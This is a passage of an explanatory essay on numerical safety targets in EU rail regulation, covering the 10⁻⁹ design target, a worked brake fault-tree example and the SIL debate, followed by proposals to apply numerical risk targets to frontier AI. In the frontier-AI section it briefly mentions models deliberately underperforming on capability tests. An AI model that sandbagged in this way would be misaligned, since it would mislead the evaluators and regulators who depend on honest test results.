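# Numerical safety targets in rail risk estimation and their use for frontier AI risks

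## How European rail law sets the 10⁻⁹ target

A numerical safety target is a fixed limit on how often something may go wrong. Engineers design aircraft, nuclear plants and railway signalling to such limits. People now disagree about whether developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should have to meet them too. The European rail target is convenient to study because its core takes up about a page of an EU regulation.

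The strictest form of the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, or one failure in a billion hours of use. It covers functions of electronic systems whose failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths. A single device running continuously would take about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. Nobody can test for that long, so a designer has to justify the figure using the failure rates of parts.

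### Hazard, risk and two kinds of failure

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out the EU's common safety method for risk assessment, which includes the 10⁻⁹ target. It defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an accident. Brake failure, for example, is a hazard, and a collision that results from it is an accident. The regulation defines risk as the frequency of accidents and incidents that cause harm, combined with the severity of that harm. The 10⁻⁹ figure is a frequency, so it is not a complete measure of risk. Severity only affects which target applies.

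Frequency per hour is the number of failures divided by operating hours. If a fleet's door controllers have failed ten times in a combined ten million hours of operation, the rate is one failure per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. The EU rail agency's *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017) defines these hours as the cumulative operating time of the system that performs the function in question, whether that system is on a train or beside the track.

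Engineers separate failures into two kinds. Random failures, such as an electronic component burning out, happen at unpredictable times but at a measurable average rate. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design, software, installation or maintenance, and they recur whenever conditions expose the mistake. Suppose a speed calculation goes wrong whenever the wheels slip on ice. Every train with that software will make the error on the same icy morning, and a thousand hours without error in summer are no evidence that the software will work on ice. Jovicic explains that railway standards treat systematic failures as impossible to quantify. Designers therefore demonstrate the numerical target only for random failures, and control systematic ones through a rigorous development process, which engineers grade in "safety integrity levels".

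### Three ways to accept a risk

The method applies when someone, whom the Commission calls the proposer, wants to change the railway. The proposer is usually a train operator or the company that runs the tracks, and sometimes a manufacturer. If the change affects safety, the proposer decides whether it is "significant". The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), the British regulator's guide to the same rules, lists six criteria for that decision: how bad a credible failure would be, how new and how complex the change is, whether anyone can monitor or reverse it afterwards, and what other recent changes it adds to.

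For a significant change, the proposer identifies every reasonably foreseeable hazard and sets aside those whose risk is so small that no further measure would be reasonable. The Office of Rail and Road gives as examples a meteorite impact, which is too rare to act on, and a paper cut, which is too trivial. The risk from every other hazard has to be judged acceptable under at least one of three risk acceptance principles.

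The proposer can apply a code of practice, a written set of rules that controls the hazard if people follow it correctly. The code must be relevant to the hazard. If it isn't widely recognised in the railway sector, the proposer must justify it to an independent assessor. Once a suitable code covers the hazard, the European Commission treats the risk as acceptable and requires no further analysis.

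The proposer can also compare the new system with a reference system, which is an existing system that has proved acceptably safe in use, would still qualify for approval today, and has similar functions and operating conditions. Where the new system differs from the reference system, the proposer must show that it is at least as safe.

Under explicit risk estimation, the proposer estimates how often the hazard will lead to harm and how severe the harm will be, in numbers, words or both, and compares the result with a criterion from EU law or national rules. According to the European Commission, proposers often take this route for complex or innovative changes. This is probably because a novel system may have no code of practice and no close equivalent.

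The proposer chooses among the principles. An independent assessment body checks the work but must not impose a principle. Point 2.5.1 makes this slightly less clear, because it calls for explicit estimation when the other two principles do not cover a hazard, which could suggest that estimation is a last resort. Jovicic finds no order of priority in the rules, and the preamble to the 2013 regulation supports that reading by making the proposer responsible for the choice. Even a proposer who chooses explicit estimation can do it qualitatively, without using the 10⁻⁹ target.

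### The two design targets

Regulation 352/2009 already contained the 10⁻⁹ figure as its only criterion for technical systems. The European Commission meant to add more criteria in 2013, but checking that they would preserve existing safety levels took longer than expected, so Regulation 402/2013 kept the single criterion. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added the other criteria and rewrote most of the section on explicit risk estimation.

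Point 2.5.5 now has two severity classes. A catastrophic accident typically affects a large number of people and causes multiple deaths. If the failure of a function has a credible potential to lead directly to such an accident, the proposer has to demonstrate a failure frequency of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour or less, and then need not reduce the risk further. A critical accident typically affects a very small number of people and causes at least one death. The maximum failure frequency for that class is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour, or one failure in ten million hours. Jovicic's guide lists loss of braking on a whole train as an example of the catastrophic class and a single door opening while the train is moving as an example of the critical class.

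Which target applies depends mainly on how many people are in danger, since nobody can know the death toll in advance. Jovicic suggests that a "very small number" would typically be no more than five and probably no more than three. If many people are in danger but something such as low speed rules out multiple deaths, the proposer may use 10⁻⁷, provided that the project's hazard record includes the justification and the independent assessor examines it. If the accident could injure people but not kill them, neither target applies.

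"Credible" means plausible, so the proposer can ignore far-fetched worst cases. Most derailments are not catastrophic, but a derailment can plausibly kill many people, and that potential determines its class. Jovicic warns against relying on lucky circumstances, or on past death tolls alone, when choosing the class.

"Directly" means that the accident can follow without any additional failure. If something else would have to fail, the proposer may be able to claim a barrier. A barrier is a technical, operational or organisational measure outside the system under assessment that makes the hazard less frequent or its consequences less severe. Point 2.5.9 permits a less demanding target where barriers keep the overall level of safety the same.

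Suppose, to take an invented case, that a faulty speed display leads to a collision only if the driver also misses a separate warning, and that drivers miss the warning one time in a hundred. The display can then fail at 10⁻⁷ per hour while the dangerous combination still occurs at only 10⁻⁹:

10⁻⁷ × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per operating hour.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, which they would not be if a power cut could disable both the display and the warning. Jovicic adds that someone must be responsible for the barrier and monitor whether it works as well as the proposer assumed, and that the barrier should normally be in place all the time. Jovicic also excludes actions that drivers or passengers would probably take anyway, unless a written procedure calls for them.

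Acceptance also requires more than meeting the numerical target. Under point 2.5.7, the proposer must control systematic failures through safety and quality processes that match the target. The proposer must also record the conditions for safely integrating the system into the wider railway and pass them to whoever has to demonstrate safe integration.

### The reach of the figure

The 10⁻⁹ target limits the failure frequency of one function of one technical system, not the number of accidents on a railway. An imaginary fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, runs five million hours a year in total. One function exactly at the limit would fail somewhere in that fleet about once in 200 years. If every train had 40 such functions, the fleet would have a failure about once every five years.

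Some of those failures would end harmlessly, so the accident rate from this source would be lower than the failure rate. But the calculation leaves out all accidents with other causes, such as a driver's error, a broken axle or a software mistake. It also assumes that the equipment will meet its design target in the field. Jovicic describes the target as a design requirement, which is different from the safety performance the equipment will achieve in use.

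The targets are for electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems. Proposers may not use them for purely mechanical systems, such as wheel axles, and in a mixed system they must separate out the hazards of the mechanical part and control those in some other way. The regulation doesn't mention pneumatic systems, which Jovicic takes to mean that a proposer may use the targets for them if the assessor accepts the demonstration. The targets don't cover operational and organisational changes. They also don't cover errors by people who operate and maintain the equipment, because the legal definition of a technical system excludes human operators and their actions.

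A member state also may not adopt the figures as a quantitative target for its whole railway. Jovicic considers it currently impossible to define an overall criterion that covers every contributor to safety, because the railway system is so complex and varied.

This is also why the European Commission renamed the figures in 2015, from "risk acceptance criteria" to "harmonised design targets". It wanted to keep the acceptance of risks from technical systems separate from the acceptance of operational risks and of the railway's overall risk. The old name could be misread as meaning that a society had considered a risk of 10⁻⁹ and found it acceptable. An engineer who meets a design target has shown something about a product, but not that the railway is safe enough with that product in it.

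### Mutual recognition

A common figure is mainly meant to let equipment cross borders. In 2013 the European Commission said the lack of a common approach to specifying and demonstrating safety levels was one of the obstacles to opening up the rail market. Without a common approach, a manufacturer could satisfy the authorities in one country and then face a different requirement in the next. Under mutual recognition, an assessment accepted by one state also counts in the others. The European Union Agency for Railways also presents the design targets as a way to support mutual recognition.

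Under point 2.5.6, the two targets are the strictest that anyone can require for mutual recognition. They therefore limit what states may demand, as well as setting requirements for designers.

A state can ask for a target stricter than this ceiling through a formally notified national rule, if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety. For a specific hazard, a proposer may also use a weaker target after showing that the state's existing level of safety would be maintained. Recognition is not automatic when the safety argument relies on barriers because, as Jovicic points out, barriers depend on national rules and working practices. A system that relies on them in one country may therefore need a new demonstration that equivalent ones exist in another.

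### The aviation arithmetic

None of this explains why the figure is one in a billion and not, say, one in a hundred million. Jovicic says only that the targets correspond to current safety levels in European railways, and that these are similar to the levels in civil aviation. Civil aviation does have a derivation for its target.

Aviation regulators began with the accident record, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flying hours. About a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's own systems. That makes about 10⁻⁷ crashes per flying hour from technical causes, and the regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. But an engineer who works on one system cannot check a total for the entire aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a catastrophe, and gave every one an equal share of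 the total:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flying hour.

The 100 is a round assumption, not a count. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each at its limit, the total would be 10⁻⁶, ten times what the regulators intended. Still, the aviation figure is derived from a total that was chosen using accident data. The rail regulations contain no equivalent total. They set targets for individual functions directly, and the case for the figure rests on the Commission's duty to check that the targets would at least maintain the existing level of railway safety.

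### The rules since 2015

The EU has kept the 2015 figures, though it is now preparing to review the rules around them. Michiels and Spanhoff (2025), in *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, set out the EU rail agency's case for a revision that would remove ambiguities. They did not propose to amend the risk assessment process in Annex I, which contains the targets. They were more concerned with practice, writing that the sector still struggles to apply the relevant standards after 20 years of legislation meant to move it from following rules to assessing risks.

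In June 2026 the member states' rail safety committee agreed by consensus to back a mandate for the review, according to *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026), a report of the meeting by Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen. The discussion of the risk assessment method covered matters such as the definition of a significant change, the treatment of operational and organisational changes, and the role of the assessment bodies. Nobody seems to have raised the 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ figures.

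Great Britain kept the European Commission's regulation when it left the EU. The British version still defines "highly improbable" as 10⁻⁹ per operating hour or less and "improbable" as 10⁻⁷ or less. It applies to the mainline railway, so it doesn't cover metros and heritage lines on their own networks. Assessment bodies within the UK still recognise one another's reports, but UK and EU bodies no longer recognise each other's.

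British law also has its own test of whether a risk is acceptable. The proposer must reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which generally means adding safety measures until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In principle, this could conflict with the target, because the proposer has no duty to reduce the risk further once the target is met. In practice, the Office of Rail and Road does not normally ask for more evidence about the remaining risk if the proposer has applied the three principles correctly and put suitable controls in place.

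### The robustness condition

Point 2.5.12 applies to every explicit risk estimate, whether or not the proposer uses the design targets. The method must correctly reflect the system in all its modes of operation, and the results must be accurate enough to give decision-makers a robust basis. The European Commission adds: "Minor changes in input assumptions or prerequisites shall not result in significantly different requirements."

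The example of the driver and the faulty speed display shows how precise the estimate of driver error must be. If drivers miss one warning in a hundred, the display may fail at a rate of up to 10⁻⁷ per hour. If they miss one in 90, the limit tightens to 0.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is too small a change to justify redesigning the display. But if the evidence is too weak to show whether drivers miss one warning in a hundred or one in ten, the supplier does not know whether to design for a limit of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸.

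The condition seems to apply to this second case too, although a strict reading could exclude it because a tenfold change in an input is not minor. If the evidence fits both values equally well, choosing between them is a minor judgement that greatly changes the requirement, and such an estimate gives no robust basis for a decision.

Small changes in the inputs to a rail estimate often have little effect on the requirement, because many of the inputs are measured failure rates and the requirement moves roughly in proportion to them. The requirement is more sensitive to the severity class. Revising the number of people in danger from three to ten can move a hazard from the critical class to the catastrophic one, which tightens the requirement a hundredfold. The Commission does not quantify "minor" or "significantly different", so the proposer and the assessor have to judge. The Office of Rail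 and Road advises that assessments, particularly quantitative ones, may need sensitivity and uncertainty analyses to show which assumptions the requirement depends on.

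## How a rail design is shown to meet its target

To show that an emergency brake meets the 10⁻⁹ target, a designer divides the function into parts with known failure rates and calculates how often the whole would fail. Jovicic's guide includes a worked example from the bodies that represent Europe's railway companies, track managers and manufacturers. The calculations are short enough to check by hand, and several of the printed results are wrong, though none of the errors changes a conclusion.

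### What can go wrong with the brake

In the example, safety equipment on the train, such as the on-board part of the European Train Control System (ETCS), triggers emergency braking when a driver breaks a speed limit or ignores a signal. The equipment issues a command, a relay and valves pass it along the train, and sixteen brake actuators press pads onto the discs.

The analysts begin with a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list each way the function could fail and work out the consequences. The brake could fail to come on, come on when it isn't wanted, stay on too long, release too early, respond late or brake too weakly. An unwanted emergency stop could make passengers fall, but the analysts expect only minor injuries, so neither design target applies. A brake that stays on too long blocks the line, which is harmless as long as no other train enters it. The remaining four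 failures could cause a collision or derailment affecting a large number of people, so the analysts assign them to the 10⁻⁹ class.

They note that this target may be too strict for late or weak braking, which lengthens the stopping distance. A designer who could guarantee a limit on the extra distance might justify a weaker target. Since nobody has chosen a design yet, they keep the strict target and continue with the worst case, a complete absence of braking.

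This classification depends on judgement, and railway experts can disagree. A list in the guide puts a single door that opens on a moving train in the 10⁻⁷ class. A worked example in the same guide puts it in the 10⁻⁹ class, because the rush of air could pull out several passengers. The choice of class alone therefore changes the requirement by a factor of 100. Jovicic considers expert judgement essential where data are scarce, and quotes a draft rail standard on how to make it credible. Several experts should agree, together cover all the relevant fields, and record their assumptions so that an outsider can trace the conclusion.

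### The component rates and the fault tree

The command passes from the safety equipment to a relay, then to a valve that turns the electrical signal into a drop in air pressure. An isolating valve can also block the command if it sticks in the wrong position. The analysts give the relay and each valve a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the safety equipment a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The figures for the relay and valves come from field experience with similar trains. This is realistic, because operators can observe a rate of 10⁻⁷. In the previous section's imaginary fleet, which ran five million hours a year, such a relay would fail dangerously about once every two years. For the safety equipment, the analysts adopt the 10⁻⁹ that ETCS equipment is required to meet, a rate that no one has observed.

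How long a fault stays hidden also matters. Drivers test the brakes when they enter the cab, which the analysts assume happens every ten hours of operation. If the test fails, the operator cancels the journey and repairs the fault immediately.

The analysts combine these figures in a fault tree. They put the event they want to avoid at the top, here the absence of an emergency brake command. Below it they put the failures that could cause it, then the causes of those failures, until they reach components with known failure rates. OR gates and AND gates connect the levels. At an OR gate, any one of the failures below is enough to cause the event above, so the analysts add the rates. At an AND gate, all the failures below must be present at once to cause the event.

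The formula for an AND gate takes a little more explanation. Say that two parts fail at rates λ₁ and λ₂ per hour, and that their faults last for T₁ and T₂ hours before someone finds and repairs them. At any moment the probability that part 2 is already out of order is about λ₂ × T₂. Part 1 therefore fails while part 2 is down at a rate of λ₁ × λ₂ × T₂. Adding the cases where the parts fail in the opposite order gives

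λ = λ₁ × λ₂ × (T₁ + T₂).

The formula assumes that both rates stay constant over time and that one part failing does not make the other more likely to fail.

### Three designs

The simplest design is a single chain with one set of safety equipment, one relay and one set of valves. Any one failure disables it, so the rates add up:

10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

That is 300 times the target, so the design fails. The guide prints 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is ten times too high. The printed number equals the probability of a failure during the ten hours between tests, so someone seems to have copied that probability and labelled it an hourly rate.

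The second option duplicates everything. The safety equipment in both cabs is active, and each set sends its own command through its own relay and valves. Now both chains have to fail within the same stretch between tests:

2 × (3.0 × 10⁻⁷)² × 10 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹² per hour.

This is more than 500 times better than the target. The guide's printed figure, 9.1 × 10⁻¹², is again a ten-hour probability. The calculation is slightly conservative, because a fault that appears at a random moment is present for only five hours on average before the next test. Another example in the guide uses that average, and doing so here would halve the result.

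One drawback of duplication is that a train with one failed chain still brakes normally, so an ordinary brake test won't reveal the fault. The analysts assume that the designer adds a system to detect it. Without one, the fault could remain until maintenance staff test each component individually. If they tested every 3,600 operating hours, roughly a year at ten hours a day, the calculated rate would rise to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, only just within the target. The analysts also acknowledge that operators don't usually leave the safety equipment on in the empty cab.

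The last option keeps the single chain and counts the driver as a barrier. Drivers can see the signals beside the track and brake without help from the safety equipment. The analysts assume that a driver fails to do so once in a thousand times, a figure they take from monitoring how often drivers disobey signals. This gives

3.0 × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻³ = 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The guide prints 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ without explaining the difference.

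| Design | Rate per hour from the listed inputs | Rate printed in the guide | Result against 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Fails |
| Duplicated chain | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² | 9.1 × 10⁻¹² | Passes |
| Single chain with driver | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Passes under conditions |

The design that relies on the driver meets the target only narrowly. If drivers missed one signal in 300 instead of one in 1,000, the design would be exactly at the limit, and at one in 100 it would exceed the limit threefold. The calculation also assumes that the driver has only one chance to make a mistake for each equipment failure. If a fault lasted for hours and the driver had to stop at four signals in that time, there would be four chances to miss one, which would raise the rate to 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, above the limit. The driver's brake control also must not depend on the same relay and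 valves, because a stuck valve could then prevent the driver from braking too.

The analysts' own conditions are that the line has trackside signals, the driver is trained to obey them, and the train is slow enough for the driver to react, which rules out high-speed lines. They recommend the duplicated chain for trains that run in many countries, because national authorities may not agree that drivers fail only one time in a thousand. The driver may be enough for a train that stays in one country, or in a few that accept the figure.

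### Independence and common causes

The fault trees above cover only the command. The analysts deal with the sixteen actuators in a single calculation. Each actuator fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and is tested at least every ten hours, so the probability that a given one is out of order is about 10⁻⁵. The AND formula gives a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸⁰ per hour for all sixteen being out of order together. The guide appears to print 1.6 × 10⁻⁷⁵, but the difference hardly matters, because at either rate the expected time to such a failure is far longer than the age of the universe, about 10¹⁴ hours.

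This figure means that sixteen unrelated faults will never coincide. It does not cover failures with a shared cause, so it is not the rate at which trains lose all their brakes. If all sixteen actuators do fail together, it will be because something affected them all, perhaps a contaminated batch of pads or a mistake that a mechanic repeated at every axle. Even if that happened only once in ten billion hours, it would be 10⁶⁵ times more frequent than the calculated figure, which would add effectively nothing to the total rate.

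Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it has a large effect on the duplicated chain too. If one chain failure in 300 also disabled the other chain, the pair would fail at about 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the margin of more than 500 would be gone. The designer cannot determine from the component rates alone whether the true fraction is one in 300 or one in 30,000.

Engineers use common-cause analysis to search for these links. They look for anything the supposedly separate parts share, such as inputs, power supplies or the components that compare their outputs. They also consider what could affect all the parts from outside, including heat, vibration, chemicals, electromagnetic interference and voltage fluctuations. Then they change the design to break the links they find.

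The guide does this for a device that warns the driver when a wheel bearing overheats. With one detector, tested every 300 hours, the device must fail fewer than 6 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour to meet the target. With two detectors tested as often, each may fail up to 6 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, a hundred times the rate allowed for one. The railway can therefore buy cheaper detectors, but only if they fail independently. Jovicic points out that two physically separate sensors may still drift in the same way under the same conditions and both miss the overheating. The guide requires the two temperature sensors to use different technology, or to come from different suppliers or manufacturing batches, with labelling and record-keeping to prevent mix-ups. It does not estimate how much risk remains with these measures in place.

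### Failures that nobody assigns a rate

Design mistakes are a common cause that is particularly hard to remove, because every copy of a product contains the same mistakes. In the guide's example, a train has six doors, each with a controller that may fail at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the controllers fail independently, all six doors will open together at a rate of 6 × 10⁻³⁷ per hour. But the controllers contain software, and if they all receive the same information about the train's speed and the driver's authorisation, a programming error that opens one door will open the others at the same moment.

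In that case the analysts would require the most rigorous development process for every controller, even though each one's numerical target is only 10⁻⁷. If each controller also uses local information, such as whether there is a platform outside its own door, they think the controllers' independence can be proven and accept a less rigorous process. This may be optimistic, because the controllers could still share faulty code.

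Programming errors of this sort are systematic failures, and the calculations for the brake leave them out. They fall instead under the process requirement in point 2.5.7 of the European Commission's regulation. Jovicic regards controlling systematic failures as at least as important as controlling random ones.

Three European standards describe how to show that a rail design meets its safety target. EN 50126 covers the safety of a system over its whole life, from the first list of hazards onwards. EN 50128 covers software, and EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems. The standards aren't legally compulsory, and a designer may use another method if it is good engineering practice and the independent assessor accepts it.

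Under these standards, engineers assign the function a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4, which determines how rigorous the development process has to be. EN 50129 links each level to a range of tolerable failure rates:

| Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

A function with a target of 10⁻⁹ therefore needs a SIL 4 process, and one with a target of 10⁻⁷ needs SIL 2. *EN 50126-2:2017*, from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, allows a SIL only for electronic functions, not for people or mechanical parts. The driver in the brake example therefore has an error probability but no SIL.

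For software, the process consists of measures such as clear documentation, checks after each phase of development, control over later changes, and rules on which roles must be held by different people. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) has replaced EN 50128, and national bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. It acknowledges that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety software is free of faults. It also requires only two sets of software techniques for the four bands of failure rates, one for SIL 1 and SIL 2 and another for SIL 3 and SIL 4.

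In April 2026 the committee circulated CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment on using AI and machine learning tools to develop railway software. It offers guidance and adds no technical requirements.

### Integration, assessment and monitoring

The brake calculation holds only on certain kinds of line, with certain tests and a certain standard of driving. The designer has to record these conditions for safe integration and pass them on. For instance, an assumption about drivers becomes a duty on the train operator to recruit and train people who understand the signals on the line.

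The independent assessor examines both the calculation and the development process. Jovicic wants designers to document the reasons for their choices in enough detail for the assessor to follow them, including any use of accident statistics. These statistics can mislead if, for example, the railway records serious accidents reliably but not minor ones, or if trains have become more crowded since the data were collected.

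Once the train is in service, the operator has to keep to the test intervals, record how often the components fail, and check how often drivers disobey signals. This can reveal errors that nobody could find by waiting for the brakes to fail, because at the calculated rate for the design with the driver, the imaginary fleet would experience the dangerous combination only about once in 660 years. If the relays failed ten times as often as the designer assumed, the fleet would have about five relay failures a year instead of one every two years, and the operator would soon notice. The calculated rate for the design would then be 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, and the operator would know that it no longer met the target.

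Monitoring can correct the measured inputs in this way. It is much less useful for checking the assumption that failures are independent, because common-cause failures may be too rare to appear in the records until one causes an accident.

### The dispute over safety integrity levels

The standards put SIL 4 beside a rate of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. The main criticism of SILs is that nobody has shown that a system from a SIL 4 process will fail about that often from all causes. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, found no technical basis for connecting the failure rates to the software techniques recommended in IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems. One reason is that a process that leaves three faults in a thousand lines of code may leave 3,000 in a million lines, yet both programs would have the same SIL.

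Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, calls the reasoning circular. Engineers can't measure the failure rate of software, so they follow a recommended process, but without the failure rate it is unclear how they would tell whether the process worked. Redmill writes in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that standards differ in how they derive the levels and none explains them satisfactorily, so people often apply them inconsistently or incorrectly.

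Under EN 50126, only random failures count towards the numerical target. The SIL expresses confidence in a process and adds nothing to the sum. A defender can therefore reply that the critics expect something the standards were never meant to provide. That describes the rules fairly, but Short argues in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* that if systematic failures are in practice much more frequent than the tolerable rate, the system is not as safe as it needs to be, whichever failures the designer counted.

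Short, a retired signalling engineer, also questions how deep the distinction is. A component burns out for physical reasons, and someone who knew its exact condition could predict the failure. A software fault causes a failure when a particular input arrives, and the operator doesn't know when that will be. Both failures look random to the operator. Nobody can predict the rate of software failures from the design, but someone could count them after enough operating experience.

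Bishop has a more constructive reply, which is to treat a SIL as a probability that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. The argument uses a worst-case formula. If a program starts its tests with N dangerous faults, and developers fix each one the first time it causes a failure, then after T hours of testing the dangerous failure rate is at most

N ÷ (2.718 × T).

The least strict rate that still counts as SIL 4 is 10⁻⁸ per hour. To meet that limit with 10,000 hours of realistic testing, N has to be about 0.0003 or less. A fraction of a fault makes sense only as a probability, so the developer would need to be 99.97% sure that no dangerous fault remained. The corresponding figure for SIL 1 is 73%.

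This gives the SIL a clear meaning and suits the original purpose of avoiding faults. But the developer still has to justify the 99.97%, and Bishop concedes that it isn't easy to determine how much a technique reduces the number of faults. In Bishop's example, a team used a SIL 1 process to write 200,000 lines of code, and one or two dangerous faults probably remained when operational testing began. After 1,060 hours of final tests, the formula's worst case was a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 implies at least 100,000 hours between them. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the formula was probably too pessimistic, but 3,000 hours is far too short to support the SIL 1 figure. The system was acceptable only because other safeguards would have limited the consequences of a failure.

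Short tried to use field data from railways to test the link between SIL 4 and its failure rate. The experts who wrote the standards had relied on their own opinion for this link, when there was too little operating experience to test it. Short estimated that ETCS units and four types of electronic signalling system had since run for 710 million hours without causing an accident. Cautiously assuming one accident gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

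However, SILs concern dangerous failures, most of which do not lead to accidents. Short had no usable count of dangerous failures, so he used the British record of trains passing red signals, in which about one in 500 potentially dangerous incidents led to an accident. A ratio of 100 to 1,000 dangerous failures per accident gives a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is the SIL 2 band. Short stresses that the data omitted much of the equipment, and speculates that a fuller count could lower the rate to 10⁻⁸, the edge of the SIL 4 band.

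The estimate is closer to an upper bound than a measurement because it assumes an accident that never happened, so the true rate may well be lower. The operating record Short could assemble was compatible with the SIL 4 rate but too small to confirm it.

This uncertainty is large enough to affect the brake example, in which the analysts assumed a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the safety equipment. If the equipment failed at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the single chain with the driver would still meet the target, at 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. At 10⁻⁶, it would miss the target, at 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. The duplicated chain would still be well within the target, at about 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but this figure assumes that the equipment in the two cabs fails independently. Two identical units with the same software fault could fail together.

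## The case for numerical risk targets for frontier AI

Some researchers want regulators to set a numerical limit on frontier AI risk in advance and compare an estimate with it, roughly as EU law does for a train's brakes. They want this even though a frontier AI model has no parts with known failure rates, such as the relays and valves a rail designer can start from, and the harms people fear most from it have never happened.

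*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how numerical risk targets could work for frontier AI. The developer first builds scenarios, which are chains of events leading from a hazard, such as a model that writes convincing phishing emails, to a harm, such as a power cut. It then estimates how likely each step is and how much damage would follow. Independent experts audit this work. The result might be the probability of a certain number of deaths. A regulator compares it with a limit on acceptable risk and decides whether the developer may release the model. Touzet and colleagues leave it to policymakers to set the limit.

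Other industries divide the work similarly. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, governments define acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet the definition. AI developers mostly governed themselves at the time of the comparison.

The AI proposal is more ambitious in scope than the rail target. The 10⁻⁹ figure limits failures of a single function, not the risk of a whole railway. A limit on the harm from an AI model would have to account for its users, its attackers and the defences of everyone they attack.

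### Capability scores and harm

Developers mostly test what a model can do, and add safeguards when it passes a capability threshold, a level of ability they consider dangerous. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and not a measure of harm. The score leaves out who would misuse the model, whom they would attack and what would stop them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt a certain attack 100 times a year, succeed 1% of the time and do $10 million of damage per success. The expected harm is

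100 × 0.01 × $10 million = $10 million per year.

An AI model that doubles the success rate raises this to $20 million. If the model also makes the attack so easy that criminals attempt it ten times as often, it rises to $200 million. The model's test score could be the same in both cases.

Thresholds based on test scores depend on guesses, just as numerical risk targets do. Developers can measure a score but can only guess the number of future attacks. However, anyone who decides that a certain score is dangerous has already guessed how people would use the model, usually without writing the guess down. Better estimates also can't make up for bad tests, and Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that estimates may become less reliable if models get full marks on the available tests or deliberately underperform on them.

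A developer could instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Touzet and colleagues think this is a poor substitute, because someone trying to show that a system is safe may never look for harms the argument doesn't cover. They would use the scenarios and estimates as evidence in a safety case.

### The Reactor Safety Study

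Supporters of numerical targets most often point to nuclear power. American regulators originally judged reactors without calculating probabilities. Designers had to show that a plant could withstand a list of credible accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe, and had to build in several layers of protection.

Early attempts to add probabilities went badly. In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. The AEC polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). According to an official history, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), some experts refused to give a number because doing so would encourage the belief that anyone could know it.

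The AEC tried again in the mid-1960s to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. One contractor concluded that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, gave probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year, at least 200,000 times lower. Staff considered the figures useless, and the AEC didn't publish them, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021).

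General Electric, a reactor manufacturer, put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts put them between one in 10,000 and one in 100. A shared manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor, and common-cause failures like this make a figure as low as General Electric's hard to believe. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, accused the company of using "fake probabilities".

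By then, however, the AEC had a reason to want credible estimates of accident probability. In 1966 experts realised that a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment building. Regulators could no longer argue that the public would be safe even in the worst accident, so they had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely. The AEC also faced political pressure from a senator who had asked to see the unpublished work. It refused but promised a new study.

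In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the study. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned that the results would lack precision. A team of nearly 60 used fault trees, like those in the brake example, to calculate how often safety systems would fail. They also used event trees, which follow an accident forwards from its first cause, to work out what would happen next.

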